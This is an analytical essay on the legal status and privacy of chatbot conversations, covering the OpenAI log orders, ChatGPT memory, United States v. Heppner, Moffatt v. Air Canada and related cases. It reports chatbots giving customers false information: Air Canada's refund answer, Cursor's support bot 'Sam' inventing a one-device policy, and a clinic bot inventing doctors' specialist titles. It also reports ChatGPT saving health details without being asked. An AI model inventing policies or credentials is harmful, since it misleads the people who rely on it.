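News reports often confuse the preservation order with a later order in the same litigation, which covered different chats and required OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of its logs.

| | Preservation order | Production order |
|---|---|---|
| **What OpenAI had to do** | Keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted | Give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million de-identified chats |
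| **Period of the chats** | About April to September 2025 | December 2022 to November 2024 |
| **Deleted chats** | Included | Excluded |
| **Who gets to see them** | A small team at OpenAI | The plaintiffs in the case |
| **What happened to the order** | Ended for most new chats on 26 September 2025 | Upheld on 5 January 2026 |

The period and the exclusions in the right-hand column come from the law firm Anderson Kill, which says the sample also left out temporary chats and Enterprise logs. The delete button therefore did protect people from this order, since someone who had deleted a chat in 2023 could be sure that it was not among the 20 million.

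OpenAI objected in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), calling the order "one of the largest transfers of private personal information ever" by a federal trial court. It said the plaintiffs had conceded that only 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations might help to prove copying. That is 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million chats. OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only what was relevant, but Judge Wang rejected this proposal and Judge Stein upheld her decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes Stein's view that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the documents.

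How much the balance protects users depends on how well de-identification works. Removing names, addresses and telephone numbers is fairly easy, but a person may still be recognisable from her job, her town and her illness, and the chat may be entirely about those. On 9 March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before the company installed a filter against reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

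### Temporary Chat

ChatGPT users can turn on Temporary Chat before starting a conversation. OpenAI says these conversations do not appear in the user's history, and that it does not use them to train models or create memories. OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

OpenAI can keep a temporary chat for 30 days, the same as a deleted one, although the name suggests that the conversation ends when the user closes the window. The mode's advantages are that the user doesn't have to remember to delete anything and that the chat stays out of training and memory. As with deletion, the guarantee is a published promise. It permits safety review during the 30 days, and a legal order can extend that period.

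The 2025 order probably extended how long OpenAI kept temporary chats. It covered all output logs that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted, with no exception for temporary chats, and the exemptions OpenAI listed for its customers didn't include them either. If an American opened a temporary chat on a free account in June 2025, OpenAI may well have kept it longer than many of the chats she deleted in 2024.

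### Memory

ChatGPT can also carry information from one conversation into others. If a user mentions an illness while asking about a recipe, ChatGPT may save that fact and use it weeks later. When OpenAI introduced this feature in 2024, it told users that deleting a chat did not erase the memories saved from it, which they had to delete separately.

Many users seem to expect sensitive disclosures to stay within a session. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Zhiping Zhang and colleagues for the claim that most users wrongly expect this. That study combined users' chat histories with interviews. Interviews are a good way to find out what people believe but a weak basis for saying that most people believe it.

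People may also not think about privacy while using a chatbot. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) gave ten computer science students a simulated ChatGPT and tasks, such as drafting emails, that involved personal details. The students did not know that the study was about privacy, and in the first session they focused on the tasks and showed little concern for privacy. In the second session, a panel flagged names, addresses and similar details before a message was sent, and offered switches for memory and for training. The students then did more to protect the information. The sample was very small, and the students had less reason to worry because the details weren't their own. But even computer science students, who should know more than most people about where data goes, needed a reminder.

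Zaman and Hoque examined what ChatGPT had saved. In February 2026, 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated their full ChatGPT histories, 179,057 conversations in all. The researchers used an open model, Llama 3.3, to label the health information in each conversation and score the privacy risk from 1 to 5. They did the same for 7,051 memory entries from 766 of the users. They checked whether someone had asked ChatGPT to save an entry by searching the message just before it for phrases such as "remember this" in several languages, allowing for misspellings.

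Zaman and Hoque found health information in 21.31% of the conversations and 41.11% of the memory entries. The second figure is probably too high. Of the 2,899 entries that the model labelled as health information, 1,805 fell into a category for details such as age, gender and occupation. The model also gave 5,760 of the 7,051 entries its lowest score, which is meant for text with no personal health information. Only the other 1,291 entries, or 18%, scored higher, and Zaman and Hoque do not reconcile this count with the 2,899.

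They found that 95.36% of entries followed no recognisable request. This figure covers memories of every kind, but it implies a rough minimum for health entries. Only about 327 entries followed a request, so even if all of those had been about health, 89% of the health entries on the larger count, and 75% on the smaller, would have been saved without one. The search would have missed unusual phrasings and requests that users made earlier in a conversation, so the true shares could be somewhat lower.

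This contradicts OpenAI's help page less than Zaman and Hoque suggest. OpenAI told users there that they were in control and could teach ChatGPT something new just by saying it. But the paper's appendix also reproduces a passage in which OpenAI warned that ChatGPT might save details without being asked. A user who had read that warning had no reason to assume that ChatGPT saved details only when told to.

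According to the same appendix, OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless asked. The audit suggests that this training often worked but sometimes failed. Symptoms were the main subject of 16% of the conversations with health information but only 4% of the corresponding memory entries. For stigmatised conditions, such as mental illness and addiction, the share fell from 8% to 5%. These numbers don't support the researchers' claim that memory disproportionately retains the riskiest material. Still, 135 entries recorded a stigmatised condition. One of them, which the researchers altered to protect the user, recorded treatment for opioid addiction. Users may have asked ChatGPT to save some of these entries, but the researchers don't break down such requests by subject.

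Users with memory switched on have no guarantee that what they disclose will stay in one chat. The system can save details for use in other chats, and training only makes it less likely to save sensitive ones. Users also could not count on noticing, because when Zaman and Hoque tried the feature, the "memory updated" notice did not always appear when ChatGPT saved something.

The audit has other limits. Its participants knew how to export their data, and the labelling model could not handle some Nigerian languages, such as Hausa. The model was also instructed to assume that anyone who mentioned a symptom or a drug was talking about themselves unless they explicitly said otherwise, so a mother who asked how to treat her son's rash without mentioning him could count as a patient. In a check of 200 cases, human reviewers agreed with the model 94% of the time, but they applied the same definitions.

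OpenAI has since replaced the system that Zaman and Hoque studied. By September 2026 the default was a "Memory Summary", which a background process compiles from many conversations. Users see individual entries only if they switch back to the older version, and as far as the researchers could tell, the data export no longer contains them. Under the old system, someone who had mentioned an addiction in passing could at least open a list, find the sentence about it and delete it.

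## The chatbot as confidential adviser: United States v. Heppner

Deleting a saved memory can keep a disclosure out of later chats, but any copy on the user's own laptop remains. When FBI agents arrested the American executive Bradley Heppner in November 2025 and searched his home, the material they seized included about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. Heppner's lawyers argued that prosecutors could not use the documents because he had written them to talk to his lawyers. In *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan rejected that argument on 10 February and published his reasons on 17 February.

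Prosecutors accuse Heppner of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. By the time he wrote the documents, he had received a subpoena from a grand jury (the citizens who decide whether to bring charges) and knew he was the target of the investigation. His lawyers told the court that he had outlined a defence strategy and what he might argue about the facts and the law. They had not suggested he do this. He had typed some of what they had told him into the chatbot, and he later shared the results with them.

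Heppner needed a *privilege*, which lets someone withhold a communication even from a court. Confidentiality was not enough, because a court can order a confidential adviser to disclose what she has heard. The FBI found these documents in Heppner's home, so he would have needed a privilege even if Anthropic had kept every word secret.

### The three elements of privilege

In American federal law, attorney-client privilege protects a communication if it is between a client and his attorney, if they intended to keep it confidential and did so, and if its purpose was to obtain or give legal advice. Courts interpret the privilege narrowly because it deprives them of relevant evidence. Rakoff found that Heppner's documents failed at least two of these conditions and perhaps all three.

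The first condition was the simplest. Claude is not an attorney, and the privilege does not cover two non-lawyers discussing a legal problem. Rakoff considered this enough to defeat the claim. Some commentators had argued that this was irrelevant because typing into Claude is more like using an online word processor than talking to someone. Rakoff replied that using a word processor does not make a document privileged either. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer them, since a client's private notes for a meeting with her lawyer may be privileged whatever software she writes them in. Rakoff gave his real answer under the second condition, where he reasoned that Heppner had shared the equivalent of his notes with an outsider before his lawyers saw them.

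Rakoff also quoted *Against an AI Privilege* (2025), an article by the legal scholar Ira Robbins. According to Robbins, every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and is subject to discipline. Rakoff added that no such relationship could exist between a user and a platform like Claude.

Rakoff did not have to decide whether people can trust software, because what matters here is whether the adviser has duties and can be disciplined for breaching them. Even someone who thinks a climber can trust her rope would still agree that the rope owes her nothing and that nobody can discipline it. A lawyer who reveals a client's secrets can lose her licence, but Heppner was not chatting with anyone who faced that penalty.

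On confidentiality, Rakoff relied on Anthropic's February 2025 privacy policy, to which users consent. Under the policy, Anthropic collects users' prompts and Claude's replies, uses them for training, and may disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. It may also disclose personal data in connection with a dispute or lawsuit, even without a subpoena. Rakoff concluded that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality.

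The judge had put it more strongly at the February hearing, where he said that the AI "had an express provision that what was submitted was not confidential" (quoted in Hancock, 2026, *Your AI Conversations May Not Be Privileged*). His written opinion quotes no such provision. In it, he infers the lack of confidentiality from the rights Anthropic had reserved.

That inference is partly open to doubt, because Anthropic may never have trained on Heppner's chats. It changed its policy on training during 2025, so whether it used them depends on when he wrote them and what he had agreed to. Its right to disclose the chats would probably have been enough for Rakoff to reach the same conclusion.

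In a footnote, Rakoff applied the same reasoning about confidentiality to what the lawyers had told Heppner. Even if it was privileged, Heppner gave up the privilege by typing it into Claude, just as if he had told any other outsider. A client who pastes her lawyer's letter into a chatbot and asks for a simpler version may therefore lose protection she already had.

Rakoff called the third condition, the purpose of the communication, a closer call. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude for the "express purpose of talking to counsel". But they had not told him to use it, so Rakoff thought the question was whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude itself. When prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it replied, "I'm not a lawyer and can't provide formal legal advice or recommendations", and suggested consulting a qualified attorney.

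This reply is weak evidence of what Heppner wanted. People ask friends for legal advice even when the friends say they aren't lawyers. The prosecutors' test also shows only how Claude tends to answer that question when asked it directly, and Claude may well have discussed Heppner's defences in detail anyway. Still, the disclaimer was an accurate cue, and a user who took it seriously would have learned the fact that Rakoff considered decisive. Rakoff doesn't mention whether Heppner ever saw such a reply.

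Giving the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not help Heppner either, because a document that was not already privileged does not become privileged when a client gives it to his lawyer. Otherwise, a company could hide its accounts from investigators by sending them to a law firm.

Rakoff did not need to know what Heppner believed when he opened Claude. Heppner may have assumed that the law protects anything a suspect prepares for his lawyers, or he may not have thought about it at all. Either way, confidentiality was probably part of his trust frame, since few people under criminal investigation would type out their defence strategy if they knew prosecutors could read it.

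### Work product and the missing instruction

Heppner's lawyers also relied on the *work-product doctrine*, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff was willing to assume that Heppner had prepared the documents with litigation in mind, but still refused to protect them because Heppner had not written them at his lawyers' request and they did not reveal the lawyers' thinking. The lawyers had conceded that the documents affected their strategy later but did not reflect it when Heppner prepared them.

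Rakoff thought the doctrine exists to give lawyers a private space to think. He disagreed with *Shih v. Petal Card*, a 2021 decision in the same district that had protected material a party prepared without a lawyer's direction. That decision did not bind him. Heppner also cited a rule of criminal procedure that spares defendants from handing over their own case documents before trial. The rule didn't apply because the FBI had seized these documents under a warrant whose validity his lawyers did not challenge.

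The work-product part of the ruling has attracted more criticism than the part on privilege. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) points out that it departs from recent civil cases, which follow the wording of the rules of civil procedure and protect material prepared by "a party or its representative". McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls the rejection of Heppner's work-product claim surprising.

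Rakoff suggested that the result might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude. In that case, he wrote, Claude "might arguably" have functioned like a highly trained professional working as the lawyer's agent. This idea is known as the *Kovel* doctrine, after a 1961 case about an accountant employed by a law firm. If a lawyer needs an accountant to make sense of a client's finances, what the client tells the accountant can also be privileged.

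Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* advises that a lawyer's direction to use a chatbot must be genuine and documented, and that labelling the client's own research "for counsel" afterwards is not enough. A lawyer who emails a client five questions to put to Claude and asks for the answers has a much better claim to privilege than one who receives 31 finished documents and approves of them.

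But an instruction would not have changed what Anthropic could do with the chats. The same privacy policy would have applied, so prosecutors could still have argued that the chats were not confidential. Rakoff did not say how he would have resolved that argument.

### Civil courts and the self-represented

On the day Rakoff announced his decision, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan protected a different user's chats. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (Patti, 2026), Sohyon Warner was suing the company Gilbarco and representing herself after her lawyers withdrew. Gilbarco demanded all documents and information about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Judge Anthony Patti refused to order her to hand them over. He found the demand late and the material irrelevant or at best marginal, and he held that the work-product doctrine would protect it in any case.

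Gilbarco argued that Warner had given up this protection by using ChatGPT. Patti replied that a person can lose attorney-client privilege by sharing privileged information with any outsider, but loses work-product protection only by disclosing material to an adversary or in a way that makes it likely to reach one. He added that ChatGPT and similar programs are "tools, not persons, even if they may have administrators somewhere in the background".

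The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. McGuireWoods notes that Patti did not address attorney-client privilege. He also had several independent reasons for refusing, so his remarks about ChatGPT were not essential to the outcome. The rulings do disagree on work product, but Warner was a civil litigant representing herself, while Heppner was a criminal defendant who had lawyers and did not involve them.

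Another part of Patti's order shows why medical confidentiality should not be treated as the strongest form of protection. He required Warner to sign releases for the records of two therapists and a doctor. Gilbarco could therefore obtain records from people with a professional duty of confidence, but not the drafts Warner had made with ChatGPT, whose maker owes her no such duty. This is probably because her health was at issue in the lawsuit, while the drafts showed only how she was preparing for it.

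Patti's remark about tools also leaves out the company. If ChatGPT is only a tool, a user who types into it seems to tell nobody anything. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association published an article that defends the privilege ruling in *Heppner* and instead describes generative AI as an interlocutor. Neither description shows who can read a chat. Rakoff wrote that Heppner had shared information with "Claude and Anthropic", and only Anthropic has employees who might read it or a legal department that might hand it over.

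Other judges have since followed Patti's approach. According to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell protected a self-represented man's AI-assisted work in *Morgan v. V2X*, decided in Colorado on 30 March 2026. She distinguished *Heppner* because it was a criminal case, and because a man who represents himself cannot act without his lawyer's involvement. She also reasoned that nearly all electronic communication now passes through a third party's system, so sending text to an AI company does not always destroy any reasonable expectation of confidentiality. A New York state court found her analysis persuasive in *Assini v. Hayward* on 4 June.

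Braswell thought the case for privacy might be especially strong for chatbots, because they invite candid disclosures and the exchange "feels genuine and intimate". That feeling comes from cues, but courts sometimes protect expectations that are common and reasonable. If the cues mislead enough people into assuming their chats are private, that could become a reason for the law to make them private. Rakoff gave such feelings no weight once a written policy contradicted them.

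Braswell also had to decide when the parties could put each other's confidential documents into an AI system. The self-represented plaintiff proposed allowing it for any "secure, closed-circuit" system. Braswell rejected this as too focused on cybersecurity, and wrote a clause that requires the AI provider's contract to forbid storing or using the inputs for training, and to forbid disclosing them to anyone else except where disclosure is essential. A user can check a contract for these terms, whereas "secure" could describe almost any product.

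### Enterprise accounts

Many lawyers read *Heppner* as a ruling on consumer accounts. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) disputes commentary suggesting that any use of AI in a legal matter waives privilege. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists questions Rakoff left open, including whether a non-public tool or a different privacy policy would change the analysis. Mondaq's *Federal Court Holds AI Communications Are Not Protected By Privilege* says the analysis would probably change for subscription products built for lawyers, such as Harvey and Lexis+ AI, whose contracts prohibit training on client data and restrict disclosure.

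A better contract would solve only part of Heppner's problem. The National Law Review argues that his case depended on two facts, the consumer privacy terms and the lack of direction by a lawyer, and that changing either would change the analysis. But Rakoff wrote that the privilege claim failed on the ground that Claude is not an attorney, which was enough by itself. An employee who asks her company's own AI system whether she has broken the law might therefore have no privilege, even if the conversation is completely confidential.

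The law is least certain when the user has a lawyer and uses a confidential account to prepare for a civil case. The rules of civil procedure protect material that a party prepares for litigation, and her contract with the AI provider would make it hard to argue that she had exposed the material to an adversary. However, according to Mondaq's account of *Morgan*, courts may be more sceptical when a represented party uses AI on her own initiative, because it is less obvious that she was preparing for litigation.

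### The case for an AI privilege

If existing privileges don't cover chatbots, lawmakers could create one that does. According to Digital Trends' *Personal chats with ChatGPT are increasingly appearing in courts*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that sensitive conversations with AI should eventually have protection similar to that for conversations with doctors and lawyers. The strongest reason is that people need to be candid to get useful advice, and someone who cannot afford a lawyer may have only a chatbot to ask. Without a privilege, a poorer defendant creates evidence by asking ChatGPT the same questions that Heppner can ask his lawyers in confidence.

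The passage Rakoff quoted from Robbins supplies the main objection to Altman's proposal. Lawyers get the benefit of privilege, but they also owe duties to their clients and can be disciplined. The proposal, as reported, would protect users, but it is unclear what AI companies would have to do in return. A company could promise confidentiality and still design its chatbot to keep people talking, which a lawyer or therapist should not do.

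Altman's company also has an interest in the outcome, because a privilege for users would help OpenAI resist demands for its chat logs, such as the news publishers' demand for 20 million conversations. He could still be right, since the users in those logs would benefit too.

Robbins's objection is convincing against a privilege that covers everything anyone types into any chatbot. It is weaker against a privilege limited to services that accept legal duties to their users, such as not training on or selling what users tell them, and that a regulator could penalise or shut down. Such a service would still not be human, but the user would have someone to hold responsible. Lawmakers would also have to decide what happens when a user threatens to kill somebody, a question that has already arisen in practice.

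### What users expect

Tran and colleagues found that 82% of ChatGPT users consider chatbot conversations sensitive. This shows how much people would mind if others read their chats, but not whether they think the law would prevent it. A survey of 2,000 American adults by DuckDuckGo, which makes a private search engine, addressed the legal question more directly. According to the Vesti.bg news report *Жена мислела, че разговорите ѝ с AI чатбот са лични*, only 25% knew that the government could subpoena AI chats, and 53% did not know or were unsure that companies used their conversations for training.

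The same survey found that 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from the people they trust. DuckDuckGo sells privacy, so it benefits when people learn how little privacy they have. Also, people who have never heard that the government can subpoena chats don't necessarily believe that it can't. But for a trust frame, ignorance can have the same effect as a false belief, because a user who has never considered a subpoena will type as freely as one who is sure that the law protects her.

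### How chats reach the authorities

Governments rarely ask OpenAI for the content of chats. Digital Trends reports that in the second half of 2025 the company received 75 such requests and disclosed data in response to 62 of them, covering 84 accounts. Rakoff cites an estimate that one prominent AI platform, presumably ChatGPT, has more than 800 million weekly users. If so, OpenAI disclosed data on roughly one user in ten million over those six months.

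This number leaves out most of the ways a chat can become evidence. It would not include Heppner's documents even if he had used ChatGPT, because the FBI took them from his home. It also leaves out lawsuits between private parties and cases where the company itself contacts the police.

In August 2026 the Washington Post reviewed public records and local news reports and found 12 court cases from the previous two years in which chatbot conversations appeared. The true number is probably much higher, since lawyers and police do not present everything they collect. Digital Trends describes a Missouri case in which a man let police search his phone after someone damaged 17 cars. They found he had asked ChatGPT whether investigators could tell he was responsible, and he later pleaded guilty.

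In a Michigan civil dispute from the same review, a former employee asked ChatGPT whether his email provider could recover messages he had deleted and whether a court could order it to. According to *سرية المحادثات تنهار.. ما كتبوه لـ«شات جي بي تي» ظهر في المحكمة*, a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, his employer used the conversation to argue that he was hiding information, and the court awarded the employer additional legal fees.

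In both cases the users' questions helped to show wrongdoing, but the Post also described a teenager who had done nothing wrong. World Journal's *和ChatGPT談心變呈堂證供 至少1案定罪*, a report in a Chinese-language American newspaper, explains that the boy was suing social media companies over addiction and harm to his mental health. His father had told him that he would get a million-dollar settlement and asked what would make him happy if that didn't. In 2024 the boy asked ChatGPT what his father meant, and his conversations with it became part of the public court record. His lawyer said that a 15-year-old may tell a chatbot things he would not tell a therapist, parent or friend, without realising that they could end up in the other side's expert report.

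These users are not typical, and the average risk of one in ten million is a poor estimate of theirs, because someone who is already in a lawsuit faces an opponent with a reason to ask about chatbots. Patti noted that Gilbarco's lawyers had spent "an inordinate amount of questioning" on Warner's use of AI when they examined her under oath.

Companies sometimes contact the police themselves. In the Al Bayan report, OpenAI says its systems look for conversations that suggest an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and staff may review these and report them to the authorities. In one case it told the FBI about a Florida man who had repeatedly written to ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend. He had also sent her anonymous text messages, according to court documents cited by World Journal. In August 2026 he pleaded guilty to charges including written threats to kill and received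 eight years' probation.

Anthropic made a similar report in September 2026, about a Florida woman who had been using Claude as what she called a diary. According to the arrest report, as described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, she wrote on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office, and the next day she mentioned a new gun. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the conversation, and a human team reviewed it and informed the police. Tom's Hardware found a felony charge dated 30 September in the court records. *You are never truly anonymous* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that deputies arrested her at home. The charge has not been proven, and the court has scheduled her arraignment for 2 November.

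Under the privacy policy in force since 10 September, Anthropic may disclose data if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or property. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic's report on government requests describes emergency disclosures more narrowly, as concerning danger of death or serious physical injury. That report listed no emergency requests from police in the second half of 2025, but it does not count cases like this woman's, which Anthropic reports on its own initiative, so users cannot learn from it how often the company contacts the police.

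The charge may depend partly on whether her chat was private. According to Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’*, the Florida statute covers written threats made in a manner in which another person may view them. A paper diary in a locked drawer would presumably not qualify, but prosecutors may argue that a chat does because Anthropic staff can read it. If the court accepts this, the human review that led to her arrest, which she apparently didn't expect, will also have helped make what she wrote a crime. The ChatGPT case did not test that argument because the defendant pleaded guilty.

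It is hard to say that Anthropic should have kept quiet. British Columbia is suing OpenAI for failing to warn the police about the young person who later carried out a mass shooting there. OpenAI's safety team had flagged the account months earlier but decided that the conversations did not meet its threshold for a referral. A therapist who hears a credible threat may also have to warn someone, but a patient can look up when this applies in professional rules and laws that the therapist did not write. An AI company largely sets its own threshold and can change it.

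### The same words under other conditions

Heppner could have typed the same sentences under different circumstances and had a much better claim to protection. The table shows what each change in circumstances would have fixed and what would have remained uncertain.

| What changes | What it fixes | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| He sends the text to his lawyer and not to Claude. | All three conditions for privilege | Very little, provided that both keep it confidential |
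| His lawyer tells him to use Claude on his ordinary account. | The work-product problem, and perhaps the lack of a lawyer in the exchange | Whether Claude can count as a lawyer's agent, and whether the privacy policy still defeats confidentiality |
| He uses an account whose contract bars training and disclosure. | Most of the confidentiality problem | He is still not communicating with a lawyer |
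| His lawyer tells him to use such an account. | Possibly all three conditions, and work product | Whether a court accepts the comparison with a human agent |
| He represents himself in a civil lawsuit. | Work product, if the court follows *Warner* and *Morgan* | How courts will treat parties who have lawyers and use AI without them |

Only the first change would have changed Heppner's conversation with the chatbot. Under the other four, he would have seen the same window and could have received the same replies. The differences would have been in his contract, the court's rules and his lawyer's emails.

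## The chatbot that speaks for a company: Moffatt v. Air Canada

No law protected the confidentiality that Heppner probably assumed. But when Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt, a Canadian passenger, a false answer about a refund, the law required the airline to compensate him.

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt went to the airline's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. While there, Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could still get the reduced rate if they submitted a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

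The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the site, where the airline stated that it did not accept such requests after the trip. Moffatt bought a ticket for $794.98 (amounts are in Canadian dollars) and, five days later, a return ticket for $845.38. An Air Canada employee had told Moffatt by telephone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. The evidence does not show that the employee said whether a passenger could claim it after the trip.

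Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November, a day before flying home. In February 2023, after Moffatt emailed a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, an employee admitted that the reply contained "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. But the two sides could not agree on a refund, so Moffatt took a claim for $880 to the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia.

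### Negligent misrepresentation

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal ground for the claim. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided it in February 2024, treated it as *negligent misrepresentation*, in which a seller carelessly gives a customer false or misleading information. Such a claim has five elements, and Rivers found for Moffatt on all of them.

| What Moffatt had to show | Why Rivers accepted it |
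|---|---|
| Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care. | It was providing a service to a consumer. |
| Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. | The chatbot's reply contradicted the airline's policy, and an employee had admitted that the wording was misleading. |
| It made the statement negligently. | It had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement. | A customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not. |
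| The reliance caused a loss. | Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare. |

The negligence finding has the weakest support. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers had no evidence of how anyone had tested it. He seems to have inferred carelessness from the contradiction and from the airline's failure to explain it. An airline that could prove it regularly compared its chatbot's answers with its fare rules would have had a better defence, because negligence law does not require a company to pay for every wrong answer.

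Air Canada argued that Moffatt should not have relied on the chatbot because the correct information was elsewhere on its site. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why the linked page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. A stronger argument would have been that clicking the link takes a few seconds and more than $1,600 was at stake. Unlike someone whose chatbot misreports its own actions, Moffatt could have checked the answer against a page written by the same company. But a link on the words "bereavement fares" seems to offer more detail, so customers who think they have their answer have little reason to open it. Air Canada had published both statements and was far better placed than Moffatt to notice that they conflicted.

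The airline also argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". News reports often attribute the phrase to the airline. *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine, also says the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but in the decision this is Rivers's reading of a vaguer argument. Rivers rejected the argument because a chatbot is part of the company's website, and the company is responsible for everything on the site, whether on a fixed page or in a chat.

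Air Canada's last defence relied on its tariff, the document that contains its contract terms. The airline described the relevant terms but never gave the tribunal a copy of them, so Rivers found that it had not proven the defence.

### A correct answer and an answer someone must make good

A customer who acts on a company chatbot's answer may be assuming that the answer is correct, that the company will have to compensate her if it is wrong, or both. In Moffatt's case, the answer was false but the airline still had to pay, so only the second assumption held. In the terms introduced at the start, the guarantee was a legal duty.

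Rivers awarded Moffatt roughly the refund the chatbot had described, plus interest and tribunal fees. He took Moffatt to have paid $1,630.36 and subtracted the $979.48 that the flights would have cost at the bereavement rate, including taxes and charges. That left $650.88, and interest and fees brought the award to $812.02. Rivers made two small errors. The tickets add up to $1,640.36, and his total for the discounted outbound flight is $10 too high, so by his own method Moffatt should have received another $20.

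An answer can also be correct even if nobody would have to compensate the traveller for a mistake. Suppose an anonymous travel blog is right about refunds 99% of the time, an airline's chatbot is right 95% of the time, and a mistake costs $650. The traveller loses an average of $6.50 if she relies on the blog, with no compensation, and $32.50 before any compensation if she relies on the chatbot. The chatbot is the better choice only if she would recover her loss more than 80% of the time, ignoring the effort of recovering it.

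We don't know whether Moffatt's trust was warranted in the sense Jacovi and colleagues give the word. Few airline passengers have heard of negligent misrepresentation, and most would probably have trusted the chatbot just as much if the law had let the airline off. Still, they were relying on a better cue than a padlock. People trust a chatbot on Air Canada's website because it is Air Canada's, and Rivers held the airline responsible for the same reason. If the same chatbot had appeared on a stranger's website, a sensible customer would have trusted it less, and she would also have had a weaker claim against the airline. (A fraudster can copy the airline's website, of course, and then the cue is worth nothing.)

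### How much one small claim settles

The ruling binds no other court. In a later case, the Civil Resolution Tribunal described its own earlier decisions as "not binding", though they can be persuasive. The tribunal could hear small claims of up to $5,000, according to BC Injury Law, so a customer with a much larger loss would have had to bring the claim elsewhere.

The case did not test the law very hard either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a specialist mailing list, the private-law scholar Steve Hedley called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem "only rather superficially". An employee had represented the airline. In a reply under the same title, Daly (2024) noted that parties before this tribunal generally appear without lawyers, although he was not certain that the rule covered small claims. A lawyer would presumably have produced the tariff, and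 we can't tell whether Moffatt would then have won.

Moffatt also had to work to get the money. The decision came 15 months after the flights, and Moffatt won partly because of a screenshot. A customer who hadn't saved the chat would have had to find another way to prove what the chatbot said. The fees were $125, which the loser normally pays. A customer who has lost $100 and thinks she has an 80% chance of winning can expect, on average, to recover $80 and lose $25 in fees, a gain of $55 for months of emails. Most people would give up, and the company would keep money it legally owed them.

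### The support agent called Sam

Publicity can get results faster than a tribunal. In April 2025, users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, found that it logged them out when they switched between computers. One wrote to customer support and, Fortune reported, got an email from "Sam" saying this was expected under a new login policy. According to eWeek, the email called "one device per subscription" a core security feature. There was no such policy, and Sam was an AI system.

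The user did not know that Sam was a bot, according to dev.ua. When he posted the reply on Reddit, others took it as official, and several said they were cancelling their subscriptions. About three hours later, a Cursor representative replied on Reddit that the answer was wrong and that people could use the editor on several machines. Michael Truell, a co-founder, later apologised.

Nobody needed to sue, because Cursor was losing customers over the false answer and so had a reason to correct it quickly. It would have had much less reason if the user had believed Sam and bought a second subscription without complaining. He would then have had a loss and a claim rather like Moffatt's, perhaps even stronger on reliance, since he thought he was dealing with a member of staff.

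### Dr Rick and Dr Nick

*Moffatt* did not settle whether a company is responsible for false statements from a chatbot that runs on a language model. An airline spokesperson told National Magazine that Air Canada had developed its chatbot before generative AI became available, so a person probably wrote the false sentence. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, accordingly treats the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. A company that uses a language model might still argue that it should not be responsible for a false sentence because no person wrote it.

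A more senior court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany, rejected that argument on 12 May 2026. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had sued Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company, over its chatbot's answers about its two managing directors, known to the public as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. The chatbot had said that they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery and offered an appointment. In reply to further questions, it gave them two specialist titles that do not exist. Both men are doctors, but neither has completed specialist training. The company's website had never claimed that they had, and the company said that the chatbot had learned only from the company's own accurate texts.

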